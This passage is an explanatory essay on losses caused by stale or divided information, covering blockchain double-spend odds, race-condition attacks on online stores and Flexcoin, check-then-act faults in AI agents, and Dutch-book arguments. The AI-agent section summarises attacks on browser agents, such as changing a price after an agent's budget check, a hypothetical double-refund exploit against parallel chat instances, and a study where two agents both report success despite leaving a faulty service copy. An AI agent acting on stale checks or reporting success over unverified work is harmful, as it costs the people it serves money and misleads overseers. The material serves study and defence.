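| 30% | 10 | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The correction changes the attacker's chance of success by the largest proportion when he is weak and the wait is long, because he then needs the honest miners to be unlucky. At a depth of one block, it lowers his chance slightly, from 20.46% to 20%.

Waiting helps far more against a weak attacker than against a strong one. To keep the risk below 0.1%, Nakamoto's formula requires 5 blocks if the attacker has 10% of the computing power, 24 if he has 30% and 340 if he has 45%. Rosenfeld's formula requires 6 for an attacker with 10%. If the attacker has half the power or more, no wait is long enough. An attacker with less than half can still try, and no number of confirmations reduces the risk to zero.

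Merchants commonly wait for six blocks, a number that Rosenfeld considers arbitrary. To choose a better number, a merchant would need to know *q*, but miners don't publish their computing power in a form that others can check. In *Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains*, Ozisik, Bissias and Levine (2017) estimated the network's total power from the blocks it produced and assumed that any power that seemed to be missing was being used for an attack. On that worst-case assumption, half of the blocks had to be at least 40 deep before the risk fell below 0.1%. They calculated that if miners regularly reported their progress, a depth of 13 would be enough for 99% of blocks.

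### How network delay changes the odds

Both formulas assume that new blocks reach every node instantly. In reality, miners who haven't yet received the latest block keep working from the old one, and any block they find there doesn't lengthen the chain. The attacker avoids this wasted effort because he builds on his own blocks.

Doger and colleagues calculated the effect for an attacker with one-fifth as much power as the honest miners. His chance of success is almost the same as with no delay if every block takes 10 seconds to spread, but far higher if every block takes 300 seconds. This is because blocks are 600 seconds apart on average. With a 300-second delay, the honest miners' work counts only half the time, so the attacker finds 0.4 blocks for each honest one instead of 0.2. With a 10-second delay, he finds only slightly more than 0.2.

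Neither figure describes the real network well. In data on block delivery from 2019 to 2023, about 90% of delays were under 8 seconds, but around 1% were longer than 300. Doger and colleagues therefore modeled honest mining power as rising gradually while each block spreads. Their result still depended heavily on how many of the slowest nodes they excluded as probably not mining. Their model also assumes that all miners have equal power. Delay should matter more for ledgers that add blocks faster than Bitcoin, because each block spends a larger share of the interval between blocks in transit.

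### Who loses, and when the fraud pays

The merchant loses in both attacks because he has handed over the goods and the payment is gone. The nodes then agree on who owns the coin, and nobody else's balance changes.

The attacker risks something too in the longer-chain attack. If it fails, he has paid for the goods and has also wasted the blocks he mined in secret, each of which would have earned a reward on the public chain. In Rosenfeld's simple model, he gets the goods in any case, and with probability 1 − *r* he also loses their price and those rewards, where *r* is his chance of success. If he can resell the goods at full price, the attack pays on average when

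*r* × (price of the goods) > (1 − *r*) × (rewards lost if he fails).

An attacker with 30% of the mining power has about a 20% chance of success against a merchant who waits for five blocks, so the attack is profitable only if the goods are worth more than four times the mining rewards. If the merchant waits for ten blocks, the goods must be worth about 14 times the rewards, and the rewards are also larger because the attack lasts longer.

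As Rosenfeld notes, the attacker can pay many merchants at once and erase all the payments with one branch. The risk therefore depends on the total value of the goods, which no single merchant can see, so merchants who sell cheap goods cannot assume it is safe to ship sooner.

### Attacks on real ledgers

Rewriting a large ledger is rare. In The National's *Binance lost $6.3bn to hackers. So how secure is blockchain?* (2026), Amira Soliman, who runs a data security company, estimates that rewriting Bitcoin or Ethereum would cost billions of dollars, and adds that the attack would destroy the value the attacker wanted to steal. Smaller networks are more exposed. Attackers with a majority of the computing power rewrote Bitcoin Gold in 2018 and Ethereum Classic in 2019 and 2020. Most stolen cryptocurrency is taken in other ways. In the Binance theft, for example, the hackers used valid signatures,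 and the ledgers recorded their transfers correctly.

The clearest recent double-spend happened on April 25, 2026, on Litecoin, a later cryptocurrency based on Bitcoin. A flaw in its privacy feature let a miner withdraw more coins than he had put in. According to Bitcoinist's *Litecoin’s MWEB Bug Let An Attacker Create 85,034 LTC* (2026), developers had discovered the flaw in March, after someone used it to create about 85,000 litecoins. They recovered the coins and privately gave the large mining groups a fix.

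Not every miner had installed the fix by April, when a second person tried the same trick. Updated nodes rejected his block while the others accepted it, which split the chain. The attempt also disrupted some of the miners who had updated, and the invalid branch reached 13 blocks. According to Protos' *Litecoin had to eat its own insults about Solana’s downtime*, the two branches competed for about three hours before the valid one overtook the other and nodes discarded the 13 blocks.

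In the meantime the attacker had spent coins from the invalid branch at services that exchange currencies. The developers' *Litecoin MWEB Security Incident Postmortem*, which David Burkett published three days later, lists two losses. NEAR Intents paid 7.79 bitcoins for 11,000 litecoins, and THORChain paid about 0.007 bitcoins for 10 litecoins. Those litecoins disappeared with the branch. The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* reports that the head of a company connected with NEAR Intents put its exposure at around $600,000.

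The honest miners rewrote the chain for the attacker when they discarded the invalid branch. As in the fast-payment attack, he profited from a disagreement between copies. Here the copies disagreed because the nodes on the invalid branch had the latest blocks but checked them against old rules. Waiting for six confirmations would not have protected the exchange services if they had counted them on that branch. Nakamoto and Rosenfeld assumed in their formulas that all honest miners apply the same rules, so the formulas don't cover this case.

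Those who control a ledger can also rewrite it for reasons other than fraud. Daodu (2026) reports in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* that after the exploit, on August 30, 2026, the operators who approve blocks on the Cronos network discarded 11,000 blocks, or nearly two hours of history, to recover the money. A merchant who had shipped goods for a payment in those blocks could have lost the payment, even though this was not a double-spend.

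### Stale copies and control of the record

Only the fast-payment attack clearly exploits stale state. It works because the merchant's copy lacks the conflicting payment that other copies contain. If messages traveled instantly, every node would receive the two payments in the same order, and the merchant would reject a coin already promised elsewhere.

The longer-chain attack doesn't need any delay, though delay makes it somewhat easier. Nakamoto's formula assumes no delay and still gives an attacker with 30% of the computing power a 17.7% chance of success against a merchant who waits for five blocks. The merchant's copy of the ledger is current even though it lacks the attacker's secret branch, because every honest node lacks that branch and, until the attacker publishes it, the payment really is in the ledger they all accept. The merchant has correct information about a record that the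 attacker has the power to change.

The two attacks therefore call for different defenses. Hearing from more of the network helps the merchant against the first. A merchant facing the second would have to wait even if they could read every public copy at once.

### Two shops with one owner

The double-spending papers treat merchants as separate businesses. The argument that follows is about two shops owned by the same firm, and it does not come from those papers.

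Each shop buys an item for $80 and sells it for $100. A customer pays both shops with the same $100 coin, each shop's node shows a valid payment, and each shop hands over its item. The miners then confirm one of the payments. The firm that owns both shops receives $100 for goods that cost it $160, so it loses $60 whichever payment is confirmed. If the shops had different owners, one would make $20 and the other would lose $80, and neither could tell in advance which it would be.

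As with the trading desks in London and New York, each part accepts a deal that looks good on the information it has, and the loss appears only when their accounts are combined. The profit margin offsets this loss, as the half-spread did for the desks. If each item cost the firm $40, it would still make $20, compared with $120 from two honest sales. But the margin protects the firm less as the number of shops grows, because it hands over one item per shop and still receives only one payment. With five shops, it would lose $100. Karame and colleagues expected that an attacker with enough helper nodes could spend one coin at many merchants, though each extra merchant made detection more likely.

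The customer knows about both payments, but each of the firm's shops knows about only one. The shops could discover the fraud by comparing payments before handing over the goods, without waiting ten minutes for a block. Separate merchants could do this too, but they have less reason to.

Comparing payments wouldn't help against the longer-chain attack. Both shops would see the same confirmed payment, accept it as valid, and later lose it. A firm with only one shop would be just as vulnerable. If the firm kept its own ledger, with copies in its shops, an outsider could rewrite it only by gaining control of enough of the shops' computers. That would mean taking over part of the firm, whereas a customer can spend one coin at two shops without controlling any of their computers.

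## Databases and AI agents that act on old information

An online store can lose money much as the two shops with one owner can. It keeps a single record of its stock and its customers' balances, but many customers use it at once, and its server runs the same program separately for each request. Each run is a part in the sense used earlier, because it reads the record, decides and acts without consulting the others. All the runs belong to one owner, who bears every loss. The store is therefore more like a single agent than a market is, because in a market one firm's loss is usually another firm's profit.

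### Checking a balance and then paying

*ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) gives the example of a customer with $100 in an account who asks to withdraw $99. The program reads the balance, checks that it is at least $99, records a new balance of $1 and pays. If two such requests arrive together, both runs can read $100 before either records a new balance. Both checks then succeed, both runs record a balance of $1, and the customer receives $198 without the account appearing overdrawn.

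Unlike the bank with two branches, this case has only one record, and it was correct when both runs read it. The stale state is the $100 figure that one run still uses after the other has changed the record. Nothing is copied between sites, so faster copying would not help. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, because a condition that held when the program checked it may no longer hold when the program acts on it.

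Databases have long offered a remedy, the transaction, which lets a programmer group several operations into a unit. Under the strictest setting, serializable isolation, the result must be the same as if the transactions had run one after another. If each withdrawal reads the balance, checks it and writes the new one in a single transaction, only one of the two can succeed. But many databases use a weaker setting by default, and under a common one the customer could still withdraw $198 unless the program also locks the balance before reading it.

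### Flaws in twelve online stores

Faults like this can go unnoticed for years because two requests seldom collide by chance when a business gets less than a few orders per second, as most do. But an outsider can make requests collide by sending many at once. Warszawski and Bailis call this an ACIDRain attack, after ACID, an acronym for four guarantees about database transactions.

To find out how common the weakness was, Warszawski and Bailis installed 12 programs for running online stores, used by about 2 million websites, on their own computer. They shopped in each store normally and logged every command that the program sent to its database. Their analysis tool turned each log into a graph of all the ways customers' requests could overlap if repeated any number of times. It then searched the graph for cycles, where one request would have to come both before and after another. A cycle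 means that the requests could produce a result that is impossible when the store handles them one at a time.

Most of these results are harmless. The tool flagged a median of 726 pairs of operations per program, so the researchers concentrated on three rules a store must enforce: the stock count must match the orders, customers must not use a gift voucher beyond its limit, and they must pay for everything in their order. This reduced the median to 37 warnings, and the researchers then tested the possible attacks by hand.

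They found 22 vulnerabilities: nine affected stock counts, eight vouchers and five shopping carts. In some stores, a customer could add a laptop to the cart while paying for a pen, and the store would accept an order for both. In three of the programs, a customer could spend one gift card any number of times by submitting multiple checkouts at the same moment. This is a double-spend without a public ledger, in which the store itself approves every payment.

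Only five of the 22 vulnerabilities came from the database's weak default setting. The other 17 could have been exploited even under the strictest setting, because the programmers had not grouped the operations correctly. One program, Magento, locked its stock record before changing it, but checked the stock before taking the lock. Spree was the only program with no vulnerabilities. It locked the stock record correctly and checked a voucher's limit three times during checkout. The programs could have used their databases to coordinate the parts in nearly every case, but most of them didn't do so properly.

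The researchers did not attack any live store. For eight of the attacks, they slowed the connection to the database by 200 milliseconds. Store owners might have fixed the flaws themselves, although the researchers thought it unlikely that every owner had. Developers had confirmed seven of the 18 vulnerabilities reported to them. One Magento user replied that his store had shown a stock of −14 after a sale, apparently without an attack.

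### The Flexcoin theft

Flexcoin was a Canadian company that held bitcoins for its customers. On March 2, 2014, a thief took 896 bitcoins, worth about $600,000, and the company closed because it could not cover the loss, according to DW's *Flexcoin falls to hacker heist* (2014). Hacking Distributed (2014) adds that the coins were in Flexcoin's hot wallet, which is kept online for immediate use.

Flexcoin blamed the theft on a flaw in the code that handles transfers between customers. According to the company's statement, quoted in ITPro's *Hackers close Flexcoin Bitcoin exchange after stealing $600K*, the attacker sent thousands of simultaneous requests to move coins from one account to another, which overdrew the first account "before balances were updated". He repeated this through more accounts to increase the amount, then withdrew the coins.

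A simplified example shows why the amount would grow so fast. If only two requests succeed each time and each moves the full balance, one coin in the first account becomes two in the second and four in the third, and after ten transfers the last account shows 1,024. According to Flexcoin, the attacker could create false balances in its private record, which it then paid out in real coins, whereas an attacker who rewrites Bitcoin's public ledger can only take back coins he once had. The company's explanation describes a deliberate attack that bankrupted a single owner. Warszawski and Bailis knew of several similar attacks, mostly on cryptocurrency exchanges.

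### Check-then-act faults in AI agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, for example to read a file or make a payment. The results go into the model's context, the text it works from, and stay there even if the file later changes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a tool call takes milliseconds, but the model may reason for seconds or minutes before making the next one. Anything it has checked can change in the meantime.

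Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such faults in 66 simulated tasks involving banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. Each task came with a reference sequence of at least two tool calls. The researchers read these sequences and marked 56 tasks as vulnerable because a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read was still true. When GPT-4o planned the tasks itself, 55 of its plans were vulnerable.

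They then tried three defenses. The first was to reword the user's request so that the agent would be less likely to plan a check followed by a separate action, but it only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second was a monitor that stopped the agent before it used a risky pair of tools. GPT-4o had identified these pairs from the tools' descriptions alone, and the monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those the agent planned. The third defense combined risky pairs into single tools, so that the model did not stop to reason between the two steps. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, which is still about 10,000 times the typical winning margin in the London trading races.

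With all three defenses together, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may cover only runs flagged by the monitor, though Lilienthal and Hong do not give this explanation. The monitor caught 14% of the vulnerable plans, or about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the researchers missed most of the vulnerable runs, and the improvement was about three runs.

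Lilienthal and Hong identified places where an attack was possible but did not carry any out. Later researchers carried out attacks on browser agents, which use websites on a person's behalf. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that follow-up work found exploitable faults of this kind in ten open-source browser agents. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes several ways to exploit them. In one, the agent checks that a price is within the user's budget, the attacker causes the price to change, and the agent buys at the new price. These attacks exploit stale information, but they can work on an agent with only one part.

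### How often agents use an outdated reading

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, measured how often agents make mistakes because their information is out of date. They gave an agent 40 questions and a folder of files containing the answers. For each question, they planted a false fact in the files and restored the correct text as soon as the agent had read it. The agent could reopen the file before answering. In some runs, they added a note that the file had changed.

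| Correct answers out of 40 | File never altered | File corrected, no note | File corrected, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 20 | 26 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40 | 15 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 24 | 31 |

The models answered every question correctly when the files stayed the same, so the outdated reading caused the errors. The note helped only somewhat, which suggests that telling a part about a change does not ensure it will act on the new information. When Liu and colleagues instead had software update or remove the old text in the agent's context, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. The benchmark is small, and every task contains a harmful change by design, so the error rates do not show how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work.

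### Two agents working on the same system

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful measurements of several agents changing the same live system. In one test, two agents running on the same model worked on a cluster, a group of computers that run a company's services. A bad update had left three services with faulty software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of geo, one of the three services, that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

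Agent A listed the services to repair before Agent B copied one of them, geo, so the copy wasn't on the list. Agent B read which software geo was using about 4.5 seconds into the run, and at 6.1 seconds it created a copy with the same faulty software. At 8.2 seconds, Agent A repaired geo and the other two services. Both agents reported success, but the faulty copy remained, ready to serve customers. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the correct software.

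The two agents never changed the same service, so dividing the work between them would not have prevented the error. Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently, because every step was correct when the agent took it. This is true of most steps, but Agent A saw the new copy in its final check and decided it was outside its task. A more careful agent might have looked at what software the copy was running.

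The researchers built ten such conflicts, half from office tasks and half from cluster repairs, and ran each ten times. They counted a run as correct if its final state matched what the agents would have produced by working one after the other, in either order. When the agents worked at the same time with no coordination, only 13% of runs were correct. Locking everything an agent had read made the agents far more accurate, but they blocked each other so often that they saved almost no time. The researchers' own system tells an agent when something it has read changes, and lets the agent decide what to redo. Agents using it finished 1.4 times as fast as agents working one after the other, and were about 5% less accurate. In five of the 100 runs, an agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

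The 13% comes from one inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, on tasks designed to conflict. Other evidence shows that old information is often harmless. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had agents plan data systems together and found that 590 of 639 saved changes were based on outdated views of the shared material. Software that rejected such changes reduced the number to zero out of 638. But in another experiment, where each agent wrote its own section, a language model judged the results coherent whether or not the agents had read old versions. When all the agents wrote in one shared section, the software raised the share of contradictory results from 85.6% to 100%, because it preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other.

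### Failures that faster messages would not fix

Yang and colleagues argue that stale reads and overwritten changes cause many failures usually blamed on poor communication between agents. They give the example of "inter-agent misalignment", a category that accounts for 36.9% of failures in an earlier study. However, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that some failures have a different cause.

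Researchers gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent added one feature to its own copy of a program, and the two could send each other messages, which arrived by the recipient's next step. The researchers then merged the copies and tested both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. In a separate test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

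Messages reduced clashing edits but did not significantly improve the success rate. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% of them to agents that had clearly received their partner's plan but acted as if they had not. Those agents had the information in time, so instant communication would not have helped them. They failed because they reasoned poorly about their partner. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

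### Accidental conflicts and deliberate attacks

The conflicts in all these multi-agent experiments were accidental, and nobody tried to profit from the faulty copy of geo or the broken programs. An attacker could do much more damage, because he can choose when to act and repeat whatever works, as the Flexcoin thief did.

None of these studies documents an adversary profiting from disagreement between instances of the same AI system. The Flexcoin theft involved conventional software, and the attacks on browser agents were research demonstrations against single agents. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since a company that lost money this way might not disclose it.

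A hypothetical store uses an AI system to handle complaints, with a separate instance for each chat. It allows one refund per order. A customer with an $80 order opens two chats at once. Each instance looks up the order, sees that the store has not refunded it, reasons for 30 seconds and sends $80. The flaw is the same as with the gift cards, but the customer has 30 seconds to exploit it instead of a fraction of a second, and needs no special software.

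The store could prevent this by having the payment program check the order again and record the refund in one transaction, whatever information the two instances have. Correcting the mistake afterwards would be harder because, as Lyu and colleagues note, no software can undo a payment or an email to an outsider. Their system therefore delays an agent's actions of this kind until every agent ahead of it in a fixed order has finished.

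## How two coherent parts can lose together, and when they can refuse

If a store refunds the same order twice, a programmer could find and fix the fault. The problem is harder to identify when every part of an agent reasons well and the agent still loses. Philosophers have studied this using bettors who share their money but hold different opinions.

### A couple with one bank account

The name "double-agent Dutch book" comes from Christensen's *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991). In his example, as quoted in Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Christensen is out shopping with his wife. His credence in rain is 0.25 and hers is 0.5. A bookmaker approaches them one at a time. Christensen accepts a bet in which he loses $3 if it rains and wins $1 if it doesn't. His wife accepts one in which she wins $2 if it rains and loses $2 if it doesn't.

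Each bet is fair according to the person who accepts it, and each person's credences are coherent. But the couple loses $1 whether or not it rains. If it rains, they lose $3 and win $2, and if it stays dry, they win $1 and lose $2.

Ryder's example of John and Patrick works the same way, but Christensen was also answering philosophers who held that people must update their credences by a particular rule as they learn new things. They argued that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks the rule a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Christensen replied that the same reasoning would require husbands and wives to agree about the weather, which he thought was plainly wrong.

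### The profit per dollar of prize

Both bets amount to trades in a ticket that pays $4 if it rains. Christensen sells one to the bookmaker for $1, and his wife buys one from the bookmaker for $2. Neither spouse keeps a margin, but the formula below adds one. The formula is simple arithmetic and not part of Christensen's argument.

Take a ticket that pays $1 if some event occurs. One part has credence *c*₁ in the event and keeps a half-spread of *h*₁, and the other has a lower credence, *c*₂, and keeps *h*₂. The outsider buys a ticket from the less confident part at *c*₂ + *h*₂ and sells one to the more confident part at *c*₁ − *h*₁. If the event occurs, he collects $1 from one part and pays $1 to the other, so only the prices matter. His profit is

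(*c*₁ − *h*₁) − (*c*₂ + *h*₂) = (*c*₁ − *c*₂) − (*h*₁ + *h*₂),

which is the difference in credences less the two half-spreads.

Suppose the credences are 0.6 and 0.5 and the ticket pays $100. With no margin, the outsider buys for $50, sells for $60 and makes $10. If each part keeps a half-spread of $2, he buys for $52, sells for $58 and makes $6. If each keeps $5, both prices are $55 and he makes nothing. The London and New York desks fit the same formula. Their values differed by $5 and their half-spreads added up to $2, so the outsider made $3 per share.

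Only the sum of the half-spreads matters, so one cautious part with a margin of $10 would protect a partner that kept none. When there are more than two parts, the outsider can buy at the lowest ask and sell at the highest bid among them. If all the parts keep the same margin, an agent with a hundred parts is as exposed as the two with the highest and lowest prices. The outsider can also repeat the trade or make it larger, as long as neither part learns from the trades.

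### Four conditions for the loss

The bookmaker relies on the couple sharing an account, having to honor their bets, and deciding separately, and on being able to reach both of them.

If the couple had separate accounts, rain would cost Christensen $3 and earn his wife $2, and a dry day would earn him $1 and cost her $2. The bookmaker would still be certain to gain $1, but neither spouse would be certain to lose. What the two share need not be money. Easwaran and Stern imagine two congressmen from the same party, Paul and Mitch. Paul thinks the stock market will probably rise, so he does something that gains the party one point in the polls if it rises and loses the party two if it falls. Mitch expects a fall, so he does something that gains the party one point if the market falls and loses the party two if it rises. The party loses a point whatever the market does. If Mitch belonged to the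 opposing party, Paul's party would still lose a point, but Mitch would have no reason to regret it.

If the couple could cancel bets after comparing notes, they could keep one fair bet and drop the other. They could also have declined to bet at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who refuses every bet loses nothing by having incoherent credences. Some philosophers therefore imagine a "forced betting situation", in which a person must post betting rates and an opponent chooses the size and direction of each bet. A firm that publishes quotes puts itself in a similar position while the quotes stand, though it can limit the quantity.

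The third condition is that nobody looks at the two bets together. Even one person may judge bets differently together than separately. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus would take either of two $2 bets but not both. The couple could protect themselves without agreeing about rain, for example by letting one of them do all the betting. In a reply to Christensen that Easwaran and Stern also quote, Darrell Rowbottom says that he and his wife discuss any large investment before either makes it. He thinks it would be irrational for a couple who can easily talk to go on losing shared money this way.

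Easwaran and Stern mostly side with Rowbottom. They add a case where the couple are buying dinner. The wife expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while the husband expects rain and buys a roast. Had they talked, they might have bought pasta, which suits any weather. A shared plan may not be enough for such a couple, because people who plan ahead often don't know what choices they will face. They have to agree on what odds are worth accepting, and Easwaran and Stern point out that a shared credence specifies those odds. They suggest calling the agreed figures "institutional credences", which each person could use for joint decisions while keeping a private opinion.

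Finally, a bookmaker who could reach only the wife would hold an ordinary $2 bet that he might lose. He could expect to profit only if he knew more about the weather than she did.

### Parts that only might disagree

The couple may be exposed even if their credences turn out to be the same. *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011) describes a version of Christensen's argument in which it is enough that the husband thinks his wife might be more pessimistic than he is, and would not change his mind if she were. It also gives a general recipe for exploiting this, illustrated below with invented numbers.

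The husband thinks there is a 40% chance that his wife's credence in rain is 0.5 or lower. Even if it is, his own credence will be 0.6. The bookmaker sells him two tickets:

- The first costs $60 and pays $100 if it rains, but the bookmaker refunds the price if the wife's credence turns out to be above 0.5.
- The second costs $4 and pays $10 if her credence is 0.5 or lower.

The husband considers both prices fair. If the wife's credence is above 0.5, the bookmaker refunds the $60 and keeps the $4. If it is 0.5 or lower, she will sell the bookmaker a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if it rains. The bookmaker makes $10 on the difference between $60 and $50 and loses $6 on the $4 ticket, so he again ends up with $4.

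The scheme works only because the husband gives no weight to what his wife thinks. If he lowered his credence to 0.5 on learning that hers was 0.5, he would pay only $50 for the first ticket and the profit would disappear. Bovens and Rabinowicz do not claim that he should defer to her, since he may have good reason to think she is too gloomy.

### What the outsider knows that the parts do not

A bookmaker needs no special knowledge of the world to exploit a single incoherent bettor. *Dutch books coherence and logical consistency* describes a hypothetical bookmaker with a "credence spreadsheet" that lists only the bettor's credences. Against the couple, he needs two such lists, and each spouse may have seen only one. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that if both spouses know each other's credences, the bookmaker need not know more than either of them. If they don't, he knows about a gap between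 their prices that they are unaware of.

Whether this counts as superior knowledge depends on what the couple know as a pair. In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact follows from everything its members know, taken together, even if no single member knows it. The work of the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses made the term common. Formally, each member's information rules out some possibilities, and the group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true in all the possibilities that no member has ruled out.

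One of Easwaran and Stern's examples comes close to this, although they do not use the term. In 1965, Julia in Berkeley is confident that if the Fibonacci numbers have a certain property, a famous mathematical problem has no solution. Yuri in Leningrad is confident that they have the property. The Cold War prevents them from communicating, so neither is confident that the problem has no solution. If they knew these things instead of being confident of them, they would have distributed knowledge of the answer. Easwaran and Stern hold that members of a group are under rational pressure to agree only if they share a goal and can coordinate, so they regard Julia and Yuri's situation as a tragedy, not a failure of reason.

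Each spouse, like each desk, may know only one price, but together they have distributed knowledge of the gap. Nobody can act on distributed knowledge until someone combines the pieces, as an outsider does by comparing the firm's two quotes and profiting from the difference. The bookmaker knows more than either spouse only about their credences, not about the weather.

When one part trusts another completely, the outsider needs this extra fact to be sure of a profit. The argument relies on the kind of trust Bovens and Rabinowicz discuss, but it is not theirs. Suppose London knows everything New York knows and possibly more, and New York would adopt London's value if it heard it. New York's value is then the average of the values London might have, weighted by their probabilities. If an outsider knows only what New York knows and has to trade with New York before he sees London's quote, New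 York would calculate that his profit from trading with the two desks averages zero, ignoring half-spreads. The average could not be zero if he made a profit in every case, so he cannot be sure of one. The outsider in the original example could be sure because he had seen both quotes.

### The puzzle of the hats

*The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2010) examines a group that seems to lose to a bookmaker who has no such advantage. Alice, Bob and Carol each receive a hat in the dark. A fair coin decides whether each hat is black or white. When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats but not their own. The players share their money, want only to increase the total, and start with the same credences. Any of them can bet on the group's behalf, but they cannot communicate. All of this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and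 so on.

The bets are on whether the hats are mixed, meaning not all the same color. Six of the eight equally likely combinations are mixed, so in the dark every player's credence is 3/4. The bookmaker charges the group a fair price, $3, for a ticket that pays $4 if the hats are mixed.

After the lights come on, at least one player sees two hats of the same color. Exactly one player does if the hats are mixed, and all three do if they all match. For such a player, whether the hats are mixed depends only on the color of her own, so her credence that they are mixed falls to 1/2. The bookmaker now offers $2 for a ticket that pays $4 if the hats are mixed. That is a fair price at her credence, so it seems that someone will sell him one. If several players volunteer, he chooses one at random. He has then sold a ticket for $3 and bought an identical one for $2, so he gains $1 whatever colors the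 hats are.

The bookmaker can profit without seeing any of the hats, even though the players can see all three between them and so have distributed knowledge of whether the hats are mixed. He profits because he makes his offer to the whole group. Whoever has the lowest credence comes forward, so he doesn't have to find out who it is.

In Christensen's example, one spouse may be too pessimistic, or the spouses may have started from different assumptions. The players' credences contain no error of this kind. The puzzle also doesn't depend on the passage of time. In a version from the 2011 paper by Bovens and Rabinowicz, a fourth member, Diana, has no hat and cannot see the others. The bookmaker sells her the first ticket and, at the same moment, offers to buy the second from one of the other three. Diana resembles a part that no update has reached, because her credence is still 3/4 when at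 least one of the others has moved to 1/2.

### Why the players decline

Bovens and Rabinowicz first presented this as a paradox, then found that the players have good reason not to sell. Suppose Alice sees two white hats. Her hat is equally likely to be black or white. If it is black, Bob and Carol can both see that the hats are mixed, so neither will sell. If Alice then sells, the group receives $2 and pays out $4. If her hat is white, Bob and Carol also see two matching hats. The ticket will pay nothing, and the group gains $2 if anyone sells.

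| What Alice does | Result if hats are mixed | Result if hats match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | −$2 | +$2 | $0 |
| Holds back, while others in her position offer | $0 | +$2 | +$1 |
| Holds back, as do others in her position | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the other players always offer to sell when they see two matching hats, Alice does better by not offering. She prevents a loss when she would have been the only seller, and gives up nothing when the others sell instead. The same reasoning applies to every player, so it is not a Nash equilibrium for everyone to follow this rule. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

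The players might also offer only some of the time. Suppose each of the other two offers with probability *p* when they see matching hats. If all the hats match, the probability that at least one of them offers is 1 − (1 − *p*)². Holding back is then worth ½ × $2 × [1 − (1 − *p*)²] to the group, or 2*p* − *p*² dollars. This is positive for any *p* above zero, while offering is always worth zero. The only equilibrium in which all three follow the same rule is therefore the one where nobody offers. The bookmaker is left with the first ticket, on which he gains $3 with probability 1/4 and loses $1 with probability 3/4, so he breaks even on average.

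The 2011 paper fills a gap in this analysis. The earlier version assumed that a player who sees two different colors, and so knows that the ticket will pay, would never sell one. But if all three players offered to sell regardless of what they saw, no single player could change the outcome, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. Bovens and Rabinowicz reject it because it does not survive small mistakes. If Bob and Carol might occasionally fail to offer, a player who knows that the ticket will pay can only do harm by offering one. The refusal of all three players passes this test, but so does an arrangement in which exactly one of them offers on seeing matching hats. They conclude only that the bookmaker cannot count on finding a seller, which is enough to show that he has no Dutch book.

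### Credences and posted prices

The players decline even though $2 matches the credence of anyone who sees two matching hats. To explain this, Bovens and Rabinowicz ask what Alice would learn if the bookmaker accepted her offer. Suppose that everyone who sees matching hats offers to sell. If the hats are mixed, Alice is the only volunteer and is certain to make the sale. If they match, all three volunteer and her chance is 1/3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the hats are mixed, given that the sale is open to her, is

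(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ⅓ × ½) = 3/4.

At a probability of 3/4, a ticket that pays $4 is worth $3, but Alice would be selling it for $2. The group also paid $3 in the dark. A short argument, which Bovens and Rabinowicz do not give, shows why the two amounts match. If everyone in Alice's position offers, the bookmaker always finds a seller, and each player is equally likely to be the one he chooses, whether or not the hats are mixed. Learning that she is the seller therefore returns Alice's credence to what it was before the lights came on.

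The figure of 3/4 depends on the assumption that the others sell at their credences. Once Alice works out that they won't, she knows that the bookmaker would accept her offer in either case, so she would learn nothing from his acceptance and her credence would stay at 1/2. Bovens and Rabinowicz argue that if the players' betting rates did equal their credences, each player would have a reason to use a different rate, so the rates and credences cannot be equal.

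*A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2009) offers an analogy. A man thinks there is an even chance of snow tomorrow at noon, and a friend will drive into town in the morning to place a bet on it for him. But snow at noon usually follows a cold night, after which the friend's car probably won't start. If the bet gets placed, it will therefore probably lose, so the man should not ask his friend to place it at even odds. The paper concludes that being willing to bet at a certain rate is different from posting that rate as a binding offer, because other people choose when to accept a posted offer and may accept more often when the person who posted it will lose.

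Market makers use a half-spread to guard against the same danger, though Bovens and Rabinowicz do not make this comparison. Alice could likewise ask for $3 instead of $2. In the joint-loss formula, the difference in credences is 3/4 − 1/2, which is worth $1 on a $4 ticket, so a half-spread of $1 on Alice's side removes the whole profit.

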